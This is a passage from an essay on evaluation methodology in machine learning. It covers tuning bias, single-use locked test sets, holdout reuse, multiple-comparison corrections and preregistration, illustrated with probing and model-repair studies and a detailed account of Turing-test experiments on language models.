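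Teams should choose settings on validation data only. Suppose ten settings of a new probe are equally good, and each test score contains an independent random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest of the ten scores will be about 3.1 points too high on average. If the baseline is equally good but has only one setting, the new probe will appear to lead by about 3 points. Choosing on validation data removes this error, because luck on the validation items does not carry over to the test items.

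The comparison also needs the strongest simple baseline, given the same information as the new method. If the new method uses every token, the baseline must too, and in a way that suits it. In the max-pooling episode, treating latents and raw activations identically left the baseline much weaker than it needed to be.

Choosing the baselines in advance also protects the new method. Kantamneni and colleagues looked for better baselines after the SAE probes had done well. If a team does this every time the new method wins, and stops as soon as it loses, the final result will be biased towards the negative. Their finding is probably sound, because the attention probe is an obvious choice for text with many tokens, but a pre-registered list of baselines would have removed the doubt. DeepMind made a similar effort to help the SAE probes by doing extra training on chat data.

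Random baselines show how much of a score a method would get without learning what it is supposed to learn. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training them on the same data with the same settings as the real autoencoder, over several runs. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) includes a check that takes less compute, a probe on 20 active latents chosen at random, alongside probes on the full activations. A method must at least beat a random baseline, but one that does may still score below logistic regression.

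### The same problem in claims of faster training

Research on training language models has also measured the effect of tuning. An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a model's parameters during training, and AdamW is the standard one. Researchers have proposed many replacements and reported that these reach the same quality much sooner. Such claims depend on how well each optimizer's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, was tuned. If researchers set AdamW's learning rate too low, the model improves slowly, and almost any carefully tuned rival will look fast.

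*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen et al., 2025) benchmarked 11 optimizers, tuning each one. Most of the claimed advantages over AdamW disappeared. The best alternatives kept a modest lead, but it shrank as the models grew, and at 1.2 billion parameters they were only 1.1 times as fast. That saves about 9% of the training AdamW would need, compared with half for an optimizer that was really twice as fast.

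Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of optimizers often changed during training, so a team that stopped early could pick the wrong winner. A plan for such a comparison should fix the stopping point along with the settings to search. They did not test models above 1.2 billion parameters, so it remains open whether the lead vanishes in much larger ones. Even a 9% lead would be worth having on an expensive training run. The new optimizers kept a small advantage over stronger baselines, whereas the SAE probes, averaged over the 113 datasets, had none.

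## Locked tests that can be opened only once

Each time developers try a new autoencoder on the same public probing datasets, a win on them becomes a little less convincing. A locked test avoids this problem, but a team can use it only once. Two studies from November 2026 each used up a locked test, one on a method that failed and the other on a method that won.

### A probe for the path a model rejects

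In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) asked whether a language model that chooses between two paths also holds information about the one it doesn't choose. The idea comes from research on rats at a fork in a maze, where activity in the hippocampus sometimes represents one path ahead and then the other.

Sion gave the model small mazes written as text. Each prompt listed the rules connecting randomly labelled states and the reward at each end point. The model answered only A or B, and each answer led down a different branch. Sion recorded the model's activations just before the answer and trained a probe to pick out, from six candidate labels, the state two steps along the rejected branch, which the model never writes. If the probe identified that state more reliably than simpler methods, that would be evidence that the activations contain information about the rejected path.

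Simpler methods matter because the whole maze is in the prompt. In the first version of the task, the probe had to predict the last state on the rejected branch. In all 300 pilot mazes Sion checked, this state had the smallest reward in the prompt, so a program that looked for the smallest number would have scored perfectly. Sion changed the target before recording any activations. Sion also checked that the model could do the task. Three models scored between 55% and 61% on the easiest mazes, where guessing gives 50%. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, solved all 60 easy mazes and 48 of 60 harder ones, so Sion used that model.

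Sion generated two sets of 4,800 mazes with no overlap, one for development and one to lock away. The mazes came in related pairs, and the probe had to be right on both members of a pair, which random guessing would achieve 1 time in 36. To succeed, the probe had to beat each of four rivals by a margin whose 95% interval was entirely above zero. Sion calculated these intervals by resampling whole families of mazes, to allow for clustering. The locked set yielded 293 usable pairs from 200 families, more than the plan's minimum of 180 pairs and 100 families.

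The probe got 2.0% of the pairs right.

| Rival | Rival's score | Probe's lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of the prompt's word representations | 0.0% | 2.0 | 0.7 to 3.8 |
| Probe trained on shuffled answers | 2.0% | 0.0 | −2.1 to 2.0 |
| Seven text features plus the model's A or B answer | 19.5% | −17.4 | −22.0 to −12.9 |
| Probes for the other states, then elimination | about 2.0% | 0.1 | −1.6 to 2.0 |

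The probe failed three of the four comparisons, and a rival with no access to the activations scored nearly ten times as high. Sion had reason to expect this, since the probe had scored 3.0% on development data and the text features 15.6%. The probe's leads of about zero over the shuffled and elimination rivals are weak evidence because all three methods scored near the guessing rate, much as both groups in Dhuri's experiment had zero bugs.

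### What Sion explored afterwards

Sion then looked for the cause of the failure, using only development data. The probe could not even find labels on the chosen path, which the prompt states outright. It represented each candidate label by the same numbers regardless of context, which was almost useless for random labels. When Sion instead used the model's activations as it read each label, the score for the rejected path rose to about 69% of pairs in the best configuration.

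The improved probe raised the score from 3% to 69%, but a simple control scored 81.8%. In these mazes, exactly two labels are two steps from the start, one on each branch. The control found the chosen label and then named the other one. The improved probe might therefore have been reading only the chosen path, and no number of extra mazes could show whether it was. For that reason, Sion shelved a second locked test before generating its mazes, even though its plan was already written and fixed.

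In a third round, Sion redesigned the mazes so that the rejected branch split into two paths, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. The two mazes in each pair swapped these endings. In the main version, the model read both candidate labels before it reached the lines that differed, so its activations for the labels were identical in the two mazes. Any method that used only those activations and the model's choice had to give the same answer for both mazes, so it could score no more than 50%.

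The first attempt with this design was inconclusive because the probe failed the positive control Sion had included, a check that an instrument can detect something known to be there. The plan required the probe to find a label on the chosen path 80% of the time, but it did so only 39.9% of the time. With more training mazes and a different layer, it reached 88.6%. Its accuracy at identifying which continuation led to the reward was 75.6% on the chosen branch and 52.1% on the rejected branch. The interval for the rejected branch was 48.0% to 55.7%, so the probe showed no detectable advantage over guessing there.

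Sion doesn't claim that this work overturns the first verdict or proves that the model has no information about rejected paths. The locked test was already open, and Sion had tried many configurations on the same development data. Work done under those conditions can expose a faulty instrument and suggest a new hypothesis, but it can't confirm that hypothesis. Sion also chose not to build another locked test. If the true advantage was only about 2 points, as the development data suggested, a test with 600 new families would have had roughly a 35% chance of detecting it, and readers might have mistaken a miss for a refutation.

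A different hypothesis remains, which is that the model makes the chosen path easier to read than the rejected one. The best-controlled evidence for it comes from 26 families that Sion selected after seeing results. According to Sion, a new study would need closely comparable pairs, the same rule order on both branches, equally demanding positive controls on each, and a fresh locked test.

The negative result therefore holds for one probe and is little evidence about the model. Sion could have discovered that the probe was insensitive to labels before opening the test, because the diagnosis needed only development data. If the plan had required a positive control first, Sion would have saved the locked mazes for a probe that worked.

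### A gain that survived untouched problems

In *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts*, Jha (2026) tried to repair a mixture-of-experts language model that had been damaged by removing three quarters of its experts. Experts are small networks; each layer contains many of them and sends each token to only a few. Jha removed them so that the model, which had 122 billion parameters, would fit in a 12-gigabyte file. On 44 of 120 programming problems, the smaller model repeated the same text until it reached the length limit, which the full model at the same numerical precision never did.

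An early repair failed its single-use test. Another AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, designed a small edit to the weights, and the edited model solved 81 of the 120 development problems, compared with 71 without the edit. Jha froze the edit and ran it once on 124 other problems, where the model solved 68 with the edit and 74 without it. The interval for the difference ran from −12.9 to 3.2 points, so the result was inconclusive by the three-verdict rule, but it gave no reason to continue, and Jha dropped the edit. Jha later used the damaged model's answers to those 124 problems as training material, which is a good use for a used test set as long as nobody reports scores on it again.

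The next method added small trained corrections to the remaining experts and restored two experts per layer. It solved 93 of the development problems, while the damaged model solved 84 with a setting that discourages repetition. Jha then noticed that rerunning the damaged model rescued about as many stuck problems as the new method did. To make the comparison fair, Jha gave both a rule that stops a looping answer and starts over, for at most three tries. The new method then solved 101 problems and the damaged model 88, a lead of 10.8 percentage points.

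That figure came from problems Jha had used to choose the method and tune the retry rule. Jha therefore froze the code, model files, settings, problems and decision rules, and moved to problems the study had not used. Jha ran the first 64 twice and would go on to the final test, on another 130, only if the new method's average lead was positive. The verdict in the final test would be "lead" only if the new method was at least 2 points ahead and the 95% interval lay above zero. If the interval included zero, the verdict would be inconclusive.

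| Stage | Problems | Baseline solved | New method solved | Lead in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, reused | 120 | 88 | 101 | 10.8 | 3.3 to 18.3 |
| Gate, first run | 64 | 55 | 58 | 4.7 | −1.6 to 12.5 |
| Gate, second run | 64 | 52 | 57 | 7.8 | −1.6 to 17.2 |
| Gate, both runs averaged | 64 | 53.5 | 57.5 | 6.2 | 0.8 to 13.3 |
| Final test | 130 | 104 | 116 | 9.2 | 3.1 to 15.4 |

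The verdict was "leads". Most of the 10.8-point development gain remained on the final test, although the intervals are too wide to show how much of the original gain came from selection. The final test was also fairly small. With as much disagreement between the two sides as Jha observed, 130 problems give an 80% chance of detecting a lead of about 9 points, but only about a 35% chance of detecting a lead of 5.

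The strengthened baseline makes the result more believable. Retries raised the baseline from 89 solved problems to 104 in the final test. If Jha had allowed retries only for the new method, the lead would have been 116 to 89, or about 21 points. The new method still took 1.7 times as long to run, and a baseline given the same time might have closed part of the gap. Jha did not compare the new method with other published ways of repairing such models, and cannot say whether the corrections or the restored experts produced the gain.

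One part of the plan was too lenient. It allowed the new method to lose up to 2 points on each of two older programming benchmarks, judged by the measured difference alone and not its interval. The method gained 0.6 points on one and lost 1.9 on the other, where one more failure would have exceeded the limit. The interval on the second benchmark ran from −5.6 to 1.6, so the result would have been inconclusive under a non-inferiority rule like Dhuri's. Jha calls it weak evidence against a large loss and claims a gain only on the main benchmark.

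### Why a used test cannot reverse its own verdict

If Sion had put the improved label representations into the probe and rerun it on the same 293 pairs, the score would very likely have risen. The higher score could not have overturned the verdict, even if nobody had tuned anything directly on those pairs.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) sets out the theory of how reusing held-out data can bias results. A score on held-out items is a fair estimate only if the method does not depend on those items. If researchers change the method after seeing a score, the new method depends on them. Researchers who fix a full list of methods before testing any can correct for the length of the list. That correction is no longer right when each method depends on the previous result, because the list they tried is only one of many they might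 have tried.

In their demonstration, they created 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, and split them equally into a training set and a held-out set. No method can predict coin flips with a true accuracy above 50%. A simulated analyst kept the attributes that correlated with the label in both sets, combined them into a classifier, and scored it on the same held-out set. With 500 attributes, the reported accuracy was over 63%.

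The inflation comes from adding up many small pieces of luck. Chance alone gives about 500 of the 10,000 attributes a correlation of at least 0.01, in the same direction, in both sets. Their average correlation with the held-out labels is about 0.01525, which is negligible for any single attribute. Added together, they give

pull towards the right label: 500 × 0.01525 ≈ 7.6

random spread: √500 ≈ 22.4

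ratio: 7.6 / 22.4 ≈ 0.34

A normally distributed quantity with a mean 0.34 standard deviations above zero is positive about 63% of the time, which matches the reported accuracy. A researcher who keeps each small change to a prompt or probe because it raised the test score is selecting for chance gains in the same way.

Dwork and colleagues also found a way to reuse a held-out set safely. In their procedure, Thresholdout, researchers never see the held-out data and can only query it through a program. If a method's score on the held-out set is close to its training score, the program returns only the training score. If the two scores differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out score with random noise added. After it has returned a fixed number of these noisy scores, it stops answering. Researchers therefore learn very little about the held-out items, and in the coin-flip experiment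 Thresholdout prevented the false 63%.

The formal guarantee requires more than four million held-out items to answer 20 questions to within 5 points with 95% confidence. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the theorem's values for direct use, and their experiment worked with looser settings and 10,000 items. Most AI evaluations have a few hundred tasks, so a team that wants to overturn a failure will usually find it easier to collect new tasks than to reuse the old ones. Before this work, using a fresh set for every such test was the only approach known to be safe.

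If the scoring program marked right answers as wrong, the team should fix it and rescore every method, even after opening the test. Readers should still ask how the team found the error, because researchers search harder for mistakes after a disappointing result than after a pleasing one.

### The cost of repeated tries

A new test set for every attempt removes the dependence on old items, but false wins still accumulate. Hardt (2015), in *The reusable holdout*, illustrates the problem with a well-known cartoon about testing jelly beans for a link with acne: anyone who tests enough colours will eventually find one that correlates. A method with no effect has a 2.5% chance of a false win in each independent test, so for k tests

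chance of at least one false win = 1 − 0.975ᵏ

For 20 tests, this gives the 40% mentioned earlier. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 2.5% by the number of tests. This makes each interval wider, as the last column shows.

| Independent tests | Chance of at least one false win | Corrected limit per test | Interval half-width in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
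| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.96 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.5% | 2.58 |
| 10 | 22% | 0.25% | 2.81 |
| 20 | 40% | 0.125% | 3.02 |
| 100 | 92% | 0.025% | 3.48 |

Stricter limits require more data. The software-repair team needed about 780 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point lead. If it expected to test 20 methods and corrected for all of them, it would need about 1,480 tasks for each.

Holm's method gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and never finds fewer effects. It ranks the p-values and compares the smallest with the limit divided by k, the number of tests, the next with the limit divided by k − 1, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its limit. Sion used it for two secondary tests. A correction is necessary when any single success would count. The four main comparisons needed none, because the probe had to pass all of them, and each additional comparison makes a false win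 less likely.

Retesting only the winners often takes fewer test items than making every test stricter. If a team tries 20 useless methods and gives each apparent winner one more test on new items, the chance that any of them wins both times is about 1.2%. Jha's gate was a weaker version of this retest. A useless method would pass the gate about half the time and the final test at most 2.5% of the time, so it would pass both in little more than 1% of such studies.

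All these corrections require an honest count of the attempts, which is a reason to log the failures. Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections hold even when the tests share items, as long as the team fixed the methods in advance. The chances of a false win given above, however, assume independent tests. Twenty fixed methods scored on the same items tend to have correlated results, so the chance of a false win is usually below 40%. The coin-flip experiment shows that the chance can be far higher if researchers choose each method after seeing the previous result.

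### Registering a study for a model that does not exist yet

Many researchers now use language models to label data. They can run a model as often as they like before registering anything, which lets them vary the analysis until the result is statistically significant (p-hacking). To guard against this, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers finish their procedure on current models and register it with a precise description of which future models are eligible. They then run the registered analysis on the first eligible model that a company releases. Because that model comes out after registration, nobody can have tuned the procedure on it.

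Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew no effect existed. In one, models judged which of 100 peer reviews were AI-generated, although all the reviews dated from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In the other, models compared 100 pairs of daily food logs and judged whether the second day had fewer calories. In the full dataset, it did half the time. The team tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a result as a false effect if a model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-generated or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

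| Test | False effects on one model | Gone on the next model | Share blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 73.9% | 53.5% to 87.5% |
| Food logs | 44 | 32 | 72.7% | 58.2% to 83.7% |
| The team's own registered run, both tasks | 7 | 6 | 85.7% | Not given |

The last row shows the team's own use of the protocol. The team registered the study on March 25, 2026, and the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later. When the team simulated researchers who chose the configuration most likely to carry over, the protocol still blocked at least 60% of false effects. In another simulation, on the food task, real effects reappeared on the next model about as often as when the team remeasured the same model. A researcher who registered on a random day during the study period would have waited a median of about ten days for the next release.

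The food-log result is less impressive than it looks. Of the 184 usable results, 44 (24%) crossed the 53% line. Configurations that had crossed it on one model crossed it again on the next in 12 of 44 cases (27%), so an earlier false effect hardly predicted a later one. Most of the 44 were probably luck, since random guessing would reach 53 out of 100 about 31% of the time. With 100 pairs, a one-sided significance test at the 5% level requires 59%, and only 2 of the 184 results reached that. A stricter threshold would have stopped nearly all of these false effects without any waiting. On the peer reviews, about 12% of all results crossed the line but 26% of earlier false effects recurred, so some configurations probably did produce false effects on more than one model.

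Committing in advance helps in either case because it prevents researchers from searching the new model for a favourable configuration. Four of the six models released after the registration still produced a false effect under at least one of the 11 configurations. A researcher who had waited for a newer model without registering could have found and reported that effect. But false effects carried over about a quarter of the time, ten times the 2.5% that a 95% interval allows, so the protocol should be used alongside a proper statistical test, not in place of one.

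Researchers could also register many configurations privately and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues reply that one registry blocks near-duplicate submissions and another makes every registration public after a delay. These measures make the trick harder but don't rule it out.

### Does pre-registration help in machine learning?

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg et al., 2021) proposed that language technology researchers adopt pre-registration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) responded with a dialogue that gives both sides. The objections include that pre-registration may push the field towards confirming ideas instead of finding them, make researchers less willing to take risks, and encourage flag-planting, in which people publicly claim an idea before doing the work.

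Exploration produces much of what is valuable in machine learning. Sion learned more from the unregistered rounds than from the locked test, and Jha decided to allow retries because of an unplanned look at development results. Neither plan hindered this work, because both left the development data open. The students Hofman and colleagues interviewed were divided on whether registration hinders exploration. One feared that it would limit creativity. Another worried that it would have ruled out an earlier project on how language models behave, then realised while talking that the project had been exploratory and would not have needed a plan.

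The interviews also showed how hard it is to write a specific plan. The students had 90 minutes to predict depression in teenagers from survey answers, and several needed reminders to commit to their variables and data processing. One wanted to register two different versions of the problem. Another registered one way of filling in missing answers and later decided a different way was better, but kept to the original because of the plan. That is a real drawback, although the template allows changes if researchers report them before testing. Five of the six students saw benefits, and four of those mentioned that a plan leaves less freedom to choose outcomes or measures after seeing results. All six named at least one obstacle, such as the time required. Two thought they should be able to keep revising a plan, which would defeat its purpose.

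A statement that analyses were pre-registered can also be false. In a paper on replication in the social sciences, Protzko and colleagues reported that large samples, pre-registration and similar practices had made new findings highly replicable, and stated that they had pre-registered all their analyses. Two critics, Bak-Coleman and Devezer, found no plan for the analysis supporting the claim in the paper's title. Jessica Hullman searched the public files and found plans for other analyses but not for that one. *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted the paper after an investigation of more than seven months, as Hullman (2024) recounts in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. Reviewers had apparently accepted the statement without checking it.

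Better records would help with part of this problem. Jha's software compared every code and model file with the registered version and would not run if anything differed. But such checks cannot reveal work a team did before registering. Hullman, in *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, calls pre-registration "still an honor system" and warns against treating it as a stamp of good science.

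There is little direct evidence that pre-registration makes machine-learning results more reliable. Hofman and colleagues studied six students from one university, without a comparison group, and the retracted paper was an attempt to provide such evidence in another field. The stronger argument for pre-registration is based on what goes wrong without it.

Held-out data already gives researchers some protection, so pre-registration helps more in some settings than in others. Hofman and colleagues expect smaller benefits on standard benchmarks, where the task and measure leave researchers fewer choices, and in companies that collect new data every day and will soon notice if a model has overfitted. They expect the largest benefits where new data is hard to get, because researchers are then most tempted to reuse the test set.

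But a held-out set alone does not determine which comparison counts. Sion's probe beat the weakest of its four rivals by 2.0 points on unseen mazes, with an interval from 0.7 to 3.8. Without a registered plan, Sion could have reported only that comparison and called it a statistically significant success. The registered rule required the probe to beat all four rivals, including the text features, which outscored it by 17 points.

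## The Turing test: a failure reversed by new experiments

Sion's plan specified in advance what the probe had to beat. Alan Turing was less specific in 1950 when he proposed the imitation game, now called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges text messages with two hidden witnesses, one human and one machine, and tries to tell which is the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell. Turing's paper is vague about who the interrogators should be and what counts as reliable. He predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, and some later researchers took fooling interrogators 30% of the time as the pass mark. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure was a separate prediction, not the criterion for passing.

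Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who worked together at UC San Diego, have run Turing tests on language models since 2023. They first found no evidence that GPT-4 passes. They later reported that it does, and then that judges comparing a newer model directly with a real person more often picked the model as the human.

### The first verdict

*Does GPT-4 Pass the Turing Test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) used a simpler, two-party game on a public website. Each interrogator talked to one witness for up to five minutes and then decided whether it was a human or an AI. In total, 652 people played 1,810 games, of which 1,405 were kept for analysis.

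The AI witnesses were 25 combinations of model, prompt and sampling setting. The prompts varied the model's personality and whether it should make spelling mistakes. For comparison, some interrogators met a human, and others met ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that turns the user's words into stock replies. The software gave more games to the witnesses that were doing well, which finds good prompts quickly but leaves poor estimates of the bad ones. The worst GPT-4 prompt, with a 6% success rate, played only 17 games.

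The best GPT-4 prompt convinced interrogators that it was human in 41% of its 79 games, compared with 63% for humans and 27% for ELIZA. *Who are you?* describes a similar result from a much larger public game, in which more than 1.5 million people had two-minute chats and failed to recognise bots 40% of the time.

Jones and Bergen had not pre-registered a plan. They limited their negative conclusion to the prompts they had used and thought a better prompt probably existed. They wrote that a convincing pass would require registering the systems and criteria, sampling participants at random, and correcting for multiple comparisons. They also had doubts about their volunteers, whom they had recruited through social media and had not paid. Some of the human witnesses had pretended to be bots for fun.

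GPT-4 clearly did worse than people, but the other comparisons were less certain. The 95% interval for GPT-4's best prompt runs from about 30% to 52%, so those 79 games alone could not rule out a true rate of 50%. The 14-point lead over ELIZA, a program nearly 60 years older, has an interval from about −2 to 29, so the study had not clearly shown that GPT-4 was better.

### Choosing a prompt, then testing it on new people

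The exploratory games continued until one GPT-4 prompt had reached 49.7% over 855 games. The prompt told GPT-4 to act as a young, blunt, slangy person who spells badly, is poor at maths and doesn't take the game very seriously. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, kept this prompt with small changes, such as adding more recent news. They registered five hypotheses and the analysis for each, and recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research.

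The team recruited new participants, who served the same purpose as unseen test items, and excluded 32 people who had used the game's website before. It assigned everyone at random and let each person play only once, so no interrogator gave more than one verdict. The table gives intervals calculated from the number of games.

| Witness | 2023, judged human | 95% interval | 2024, judged human | 95% interval |
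|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 63% of 260 | 57% to 69% | 67% of 101 | 58% to 76% |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 41% of 79 | 30% to 52% | 54% of 100 | 44% to 63% |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 14% of 21 | 5% to 35% | 50% of 101 | 41% to 60% |
| ELIZA | 27% of 60 | 17% to 39% | 22% of 100 | 15% to 31% |

Three of the five registered predictions held: interrogators did no better than chance against GPT-4, humans did better than GPT-4, and GPT-4 did better than ELIZA. The other two failed. GPT-4 did not beat GPT-3.5, and people who said they knew more about language models were no better at spotting them.

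A prompt picked as the best of many usually scores lower on a retest, but this one rose from 49.7% to 54%, a difference that chance could explain. After 855 games, luck could have inflated the first score only slightly. The risk of an inflated score would have been much greater if the team had picked the winner after 79 games per prompt.

The model was still GPT-4, so the improvement since 2023 probably came mostly from the prompt, although the participants had also changed. GPT-3.5's jump from 14% to 50% also suggests that the models were poorly elicited in the first study. The two GPT-4 results differ by 13 points, with an interval from about −1 to 28, so they do not conflict statistically, and the original negative result was imprecise enough to be easy to overturn.

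### Why 50% can mislead

Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4 as passing because the rate at which interrogators judged it human was not significantly different from 50%. Under that rule, a system could pass because the study was too small or careless to detect a difference. To guard against this, they also tested ELIZA. If interrogators identified ELIZA as a machine more often than chance, but not GPT-4, the experiment was at least able to detect a poor imitation.

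This check shows that the study could detect a very large shortfall, such as ELIZA's 28 points, but it is little evidence that the study could detect smaller ones. If the true rate at which interrogators judged GPT-4 human were 40%, a study with 100 games would miss the difference from 50% about half the time. An equivalence band would have been a stricter test. The interval from 44% to 63% fits inside a band of 15 points either side of 50%, but not inside one of 10.

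A bigger problem is that interrogators in a two-party game can lean towards one answer. In 2024 they judged 67% of humans and 54% of GPT-4 witnesses to be human. With equal numbers of each, they would have been right 56.5% of the time, averaging 67% for humans and 46% for machines. So a machine can be judged human more than 50% of the time while interrogators still have some ability to tell it from a person.

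Signal detection theory, a standard way to separate this kind of leaning from real discrimination, gives a rough idea of how GPT-4 would have done in direct competition with a human. Suppose that each witness leaves an impression of humanness, that these impressions follow normal distributions with the same spread for people and machines, and that an interrogator facing two witnesses picks the one with the higher impression. Let Φ be the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. Then

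distance between humans and GPT-4: d = Φ⁻¹(0.67) − Φ⁻¹(0.54) ≈ 0.34

chance that GPT-4 beats a human: 1 − Φ(d / √2) ≈ 0.41

By this estimate, the GPT-4 that passed in 2024 would have won about 41% of three-party games, and ELIZA would have won about 20%. When Jones and Bergen later ran such games, ELIZA won 23%.

Comparing GPT-4 with humans avoids the leaning problem, and GPT-4 did not match them. Jones and Bergen report a p-value of 0.017 for the difference. The raw counts make the evidence look weaker, since a 13-point gap with about 100 games on each side has an interval from roughly 0 to 27 points. The published version, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), adds a replication with undergraduates in which GPT-4o, a later model, reached 77% with the same prompt while humans reached 71%. It also weakens the main claim, stating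 that the results demonstrate a pass "on some interpretations".

### Putting the machine against a person

Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, returned to Turing's format. Interrogators chatted with a human and an AI at the same time on a split screen, then chose which was the human. A tendency to call everyone human no longer helps the machine. Comparing the machine with chance is also now the same as comparing it with human performance, because every time an interrogator picks the machine, they reject a person.

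In an exploratory study, the team tried five prompts and seven models. It chose GPT-4.5, Llama 3.1 405B (an open model from Meta) and one persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. It then pre-registered its hypotheses and ran the experiment on 126 undergraduates and again on 158 people from Prolific. Each participant played four five-minute rounds as interrogator and four as witness, which produced 1,023 games for analysis.

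The team also ran both models with a prompt that left out the persona. This prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and that its goal was to seem human. It included the rules and recent news, but no instructions on how to behave. The team also tested GPT-4o without a persona and ELIZA for comparison.

| AI witness | Wins, undergraduates | Wins, Prolific | Wins, both groups | 95% interval |
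|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 185 of 254 (73%) | 67% to 78% |
| Llama with persona | 45% | 65% | 139 of 247 (56%) | 50% to 62% |
| Llama without persona | 26% | 47% | 47 of 123 (38%) | 30% to 47% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 50 of 141 (35%) | 28% to 44% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 31 of 133 (23%) | 17% to 31% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 27 of 125 (22%) | 15% to 30% |

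No interrogator met the same AI witness twice, so these results largely avoid the problem of repeated cases that reduced the significance of Kwon's findings. The games are still not fully independent, because each human witness played several.

GPT-4.5 with the persona won significantly more than half its games in both groups. Because the experiment detected a difference here, this result does not depend on ELIZA to show that it could. Llama's pass is less certain. It won more than half its games on Prolific, but its interval among undergraduates ran from 36% to 55%, so its win rate there could be as much as 14 points below half. That result is inconclusive unless a shortfall that large is considered negligible. The paper gives a one-sided p-value of 0.08 for the undergraduate result, but its z-score implies about 0.17. Undergraduates may have been harder to fool because they could ask each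 other about campus life and current slang.

Because five minutes is short, Jones and Bergen registered a replication with 15-minute games. The 205 Prolific participants played 396 games and exchanged nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games (interval 51% to 67%), Llama won 56% (48% to 63%) and ELIZA won 17% (11% to 26%). GPT-5's lead over humans was only marginally significant after correction for multiple tests.

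The longer games may have helped interrogators a little. Llama's win rate fell 9 points from the 65% it had reached in five-minute games on Prolific, but the interval for that drop runs from about −2 to 20 points, so it could be due to chance. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is harder to interpret because both the model and the time limit changed.

### What the later studies reversed

The four changes between 2023 and the three-party study affect the original verdict differently. The better persona corrected a weakness that Jones and Bergen had named in 2023, and the use of paid participants addressed another. A new test with only those two changes would address the original claim about GPT-4, and the 2024 study came close to that. It removed the evidence that GPT-4 falls below 50% in two-party games but, as predicted, confirmed the earlier finding that GPT-4 does worse than humans.

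Testing a newer model changes the claim, so GPT-4.5's win is not evidence that GPT-4 could have won. The three-party format also changes the claim, but it makes success more impressive because the interrogator can compare the machine directly with a person. GPT-4.5 reversed the broader negative result, that no language model had passed a controlled Turing test. Of the results for GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, only GPT-4.5's meets the candidate rule's requirement that the whole interval lie above the baseline.

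The choice of comparison can change the verdict on the same data:

| Comparison | GPT-4 in 2023 | GPT-4 in 2024 | GPT-4.5 with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's 30% | Just above | Above | Above |
| ELIZA | Ahead by 14 points, inconclusive | Ahead by 32 points | Ahead by 50 points |
| Chance (50%) | Below, inconclusive | No clear difference | Above |
| Real humans | Behind by 22 points | Behind by 13 points | Ahead, 73% to 27% |
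| Same model, no persona | No such comparison | No such comparison | Ahead by 37 points |

A test of whether people can tell a machine from a human should compare the machine with a human, preferably in a three-party game. Including ELIZA helps check that interrogators are paying attention, but it is very easy to beat. Testing the model without its persona serves a separate purpose, which is to measure how much of its success comes from the instructions.

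Much of GPT-4.5's success depended on its prompt. With the plain prompt, its win rate was about 14 points higher than GPT-4o's, and adding the persona raised it by another 37. GPT-4o's 22% is therefore an untuned baseline, which readers could easily misinterpret. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* groups GPT-4o with ELIZA as baseline systems that "performed far worse". But GPT-4o had already scored 77% in the two-party game with a suitable prompt. Jones and Bergen never gave it a persona in the three-party game, so most of the gap between it and GPT-4.5 may reflect the prompt.

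If passing means being indistinguishable from a human, GPT-4.5's 73% win rate was a failure, because an interrogator who always reversed their first choice would have been right 73% of the time. Jones and Bergen reply that some people seem more human than others, so one person would also beat another more than half the time. That defence is reasonable if the question is whether a machine can take a person's place unnoticed, which is also the question that matters for fraud.

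### Results from other researchers

In *The Imitation Game According To Turing*, Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) followed Turing's instructions more closely, with three players and no time limit, and GPT-4-Turbo did not pass. Jones and Bergen cite this as one of two three-party studies in which people picked out older models more than 90% of the time. It came before their own three-party study and used a different model, so it was not a failed replication. Compared with a test that has no time limit, though, the 15-minute games look like a modest extension, and Jones and Bergen suggest that tests lasting an hour or more might be harder to pass. Running GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4.5 under the same prompt and time limit would show how much of the disagreement is due to the model, but nobody has done this yet.

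The result of an independent test in Finnish matches the later verdict. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports a pass for an OpenAI model in a three-party game developed at the University of Helsinki, in which each participant was judge and respondent at once. Judges chose a witness after every answer and gave a final verdict after at least three questions. The sample was only about 66 people. If each gave one final verdict, the study would have had an 80% chance of detecting a departure from 50% only if the departure was about 17 percentage points or more. A pass by the standard of "no significant difference" would therefore be fairly weak evidence.

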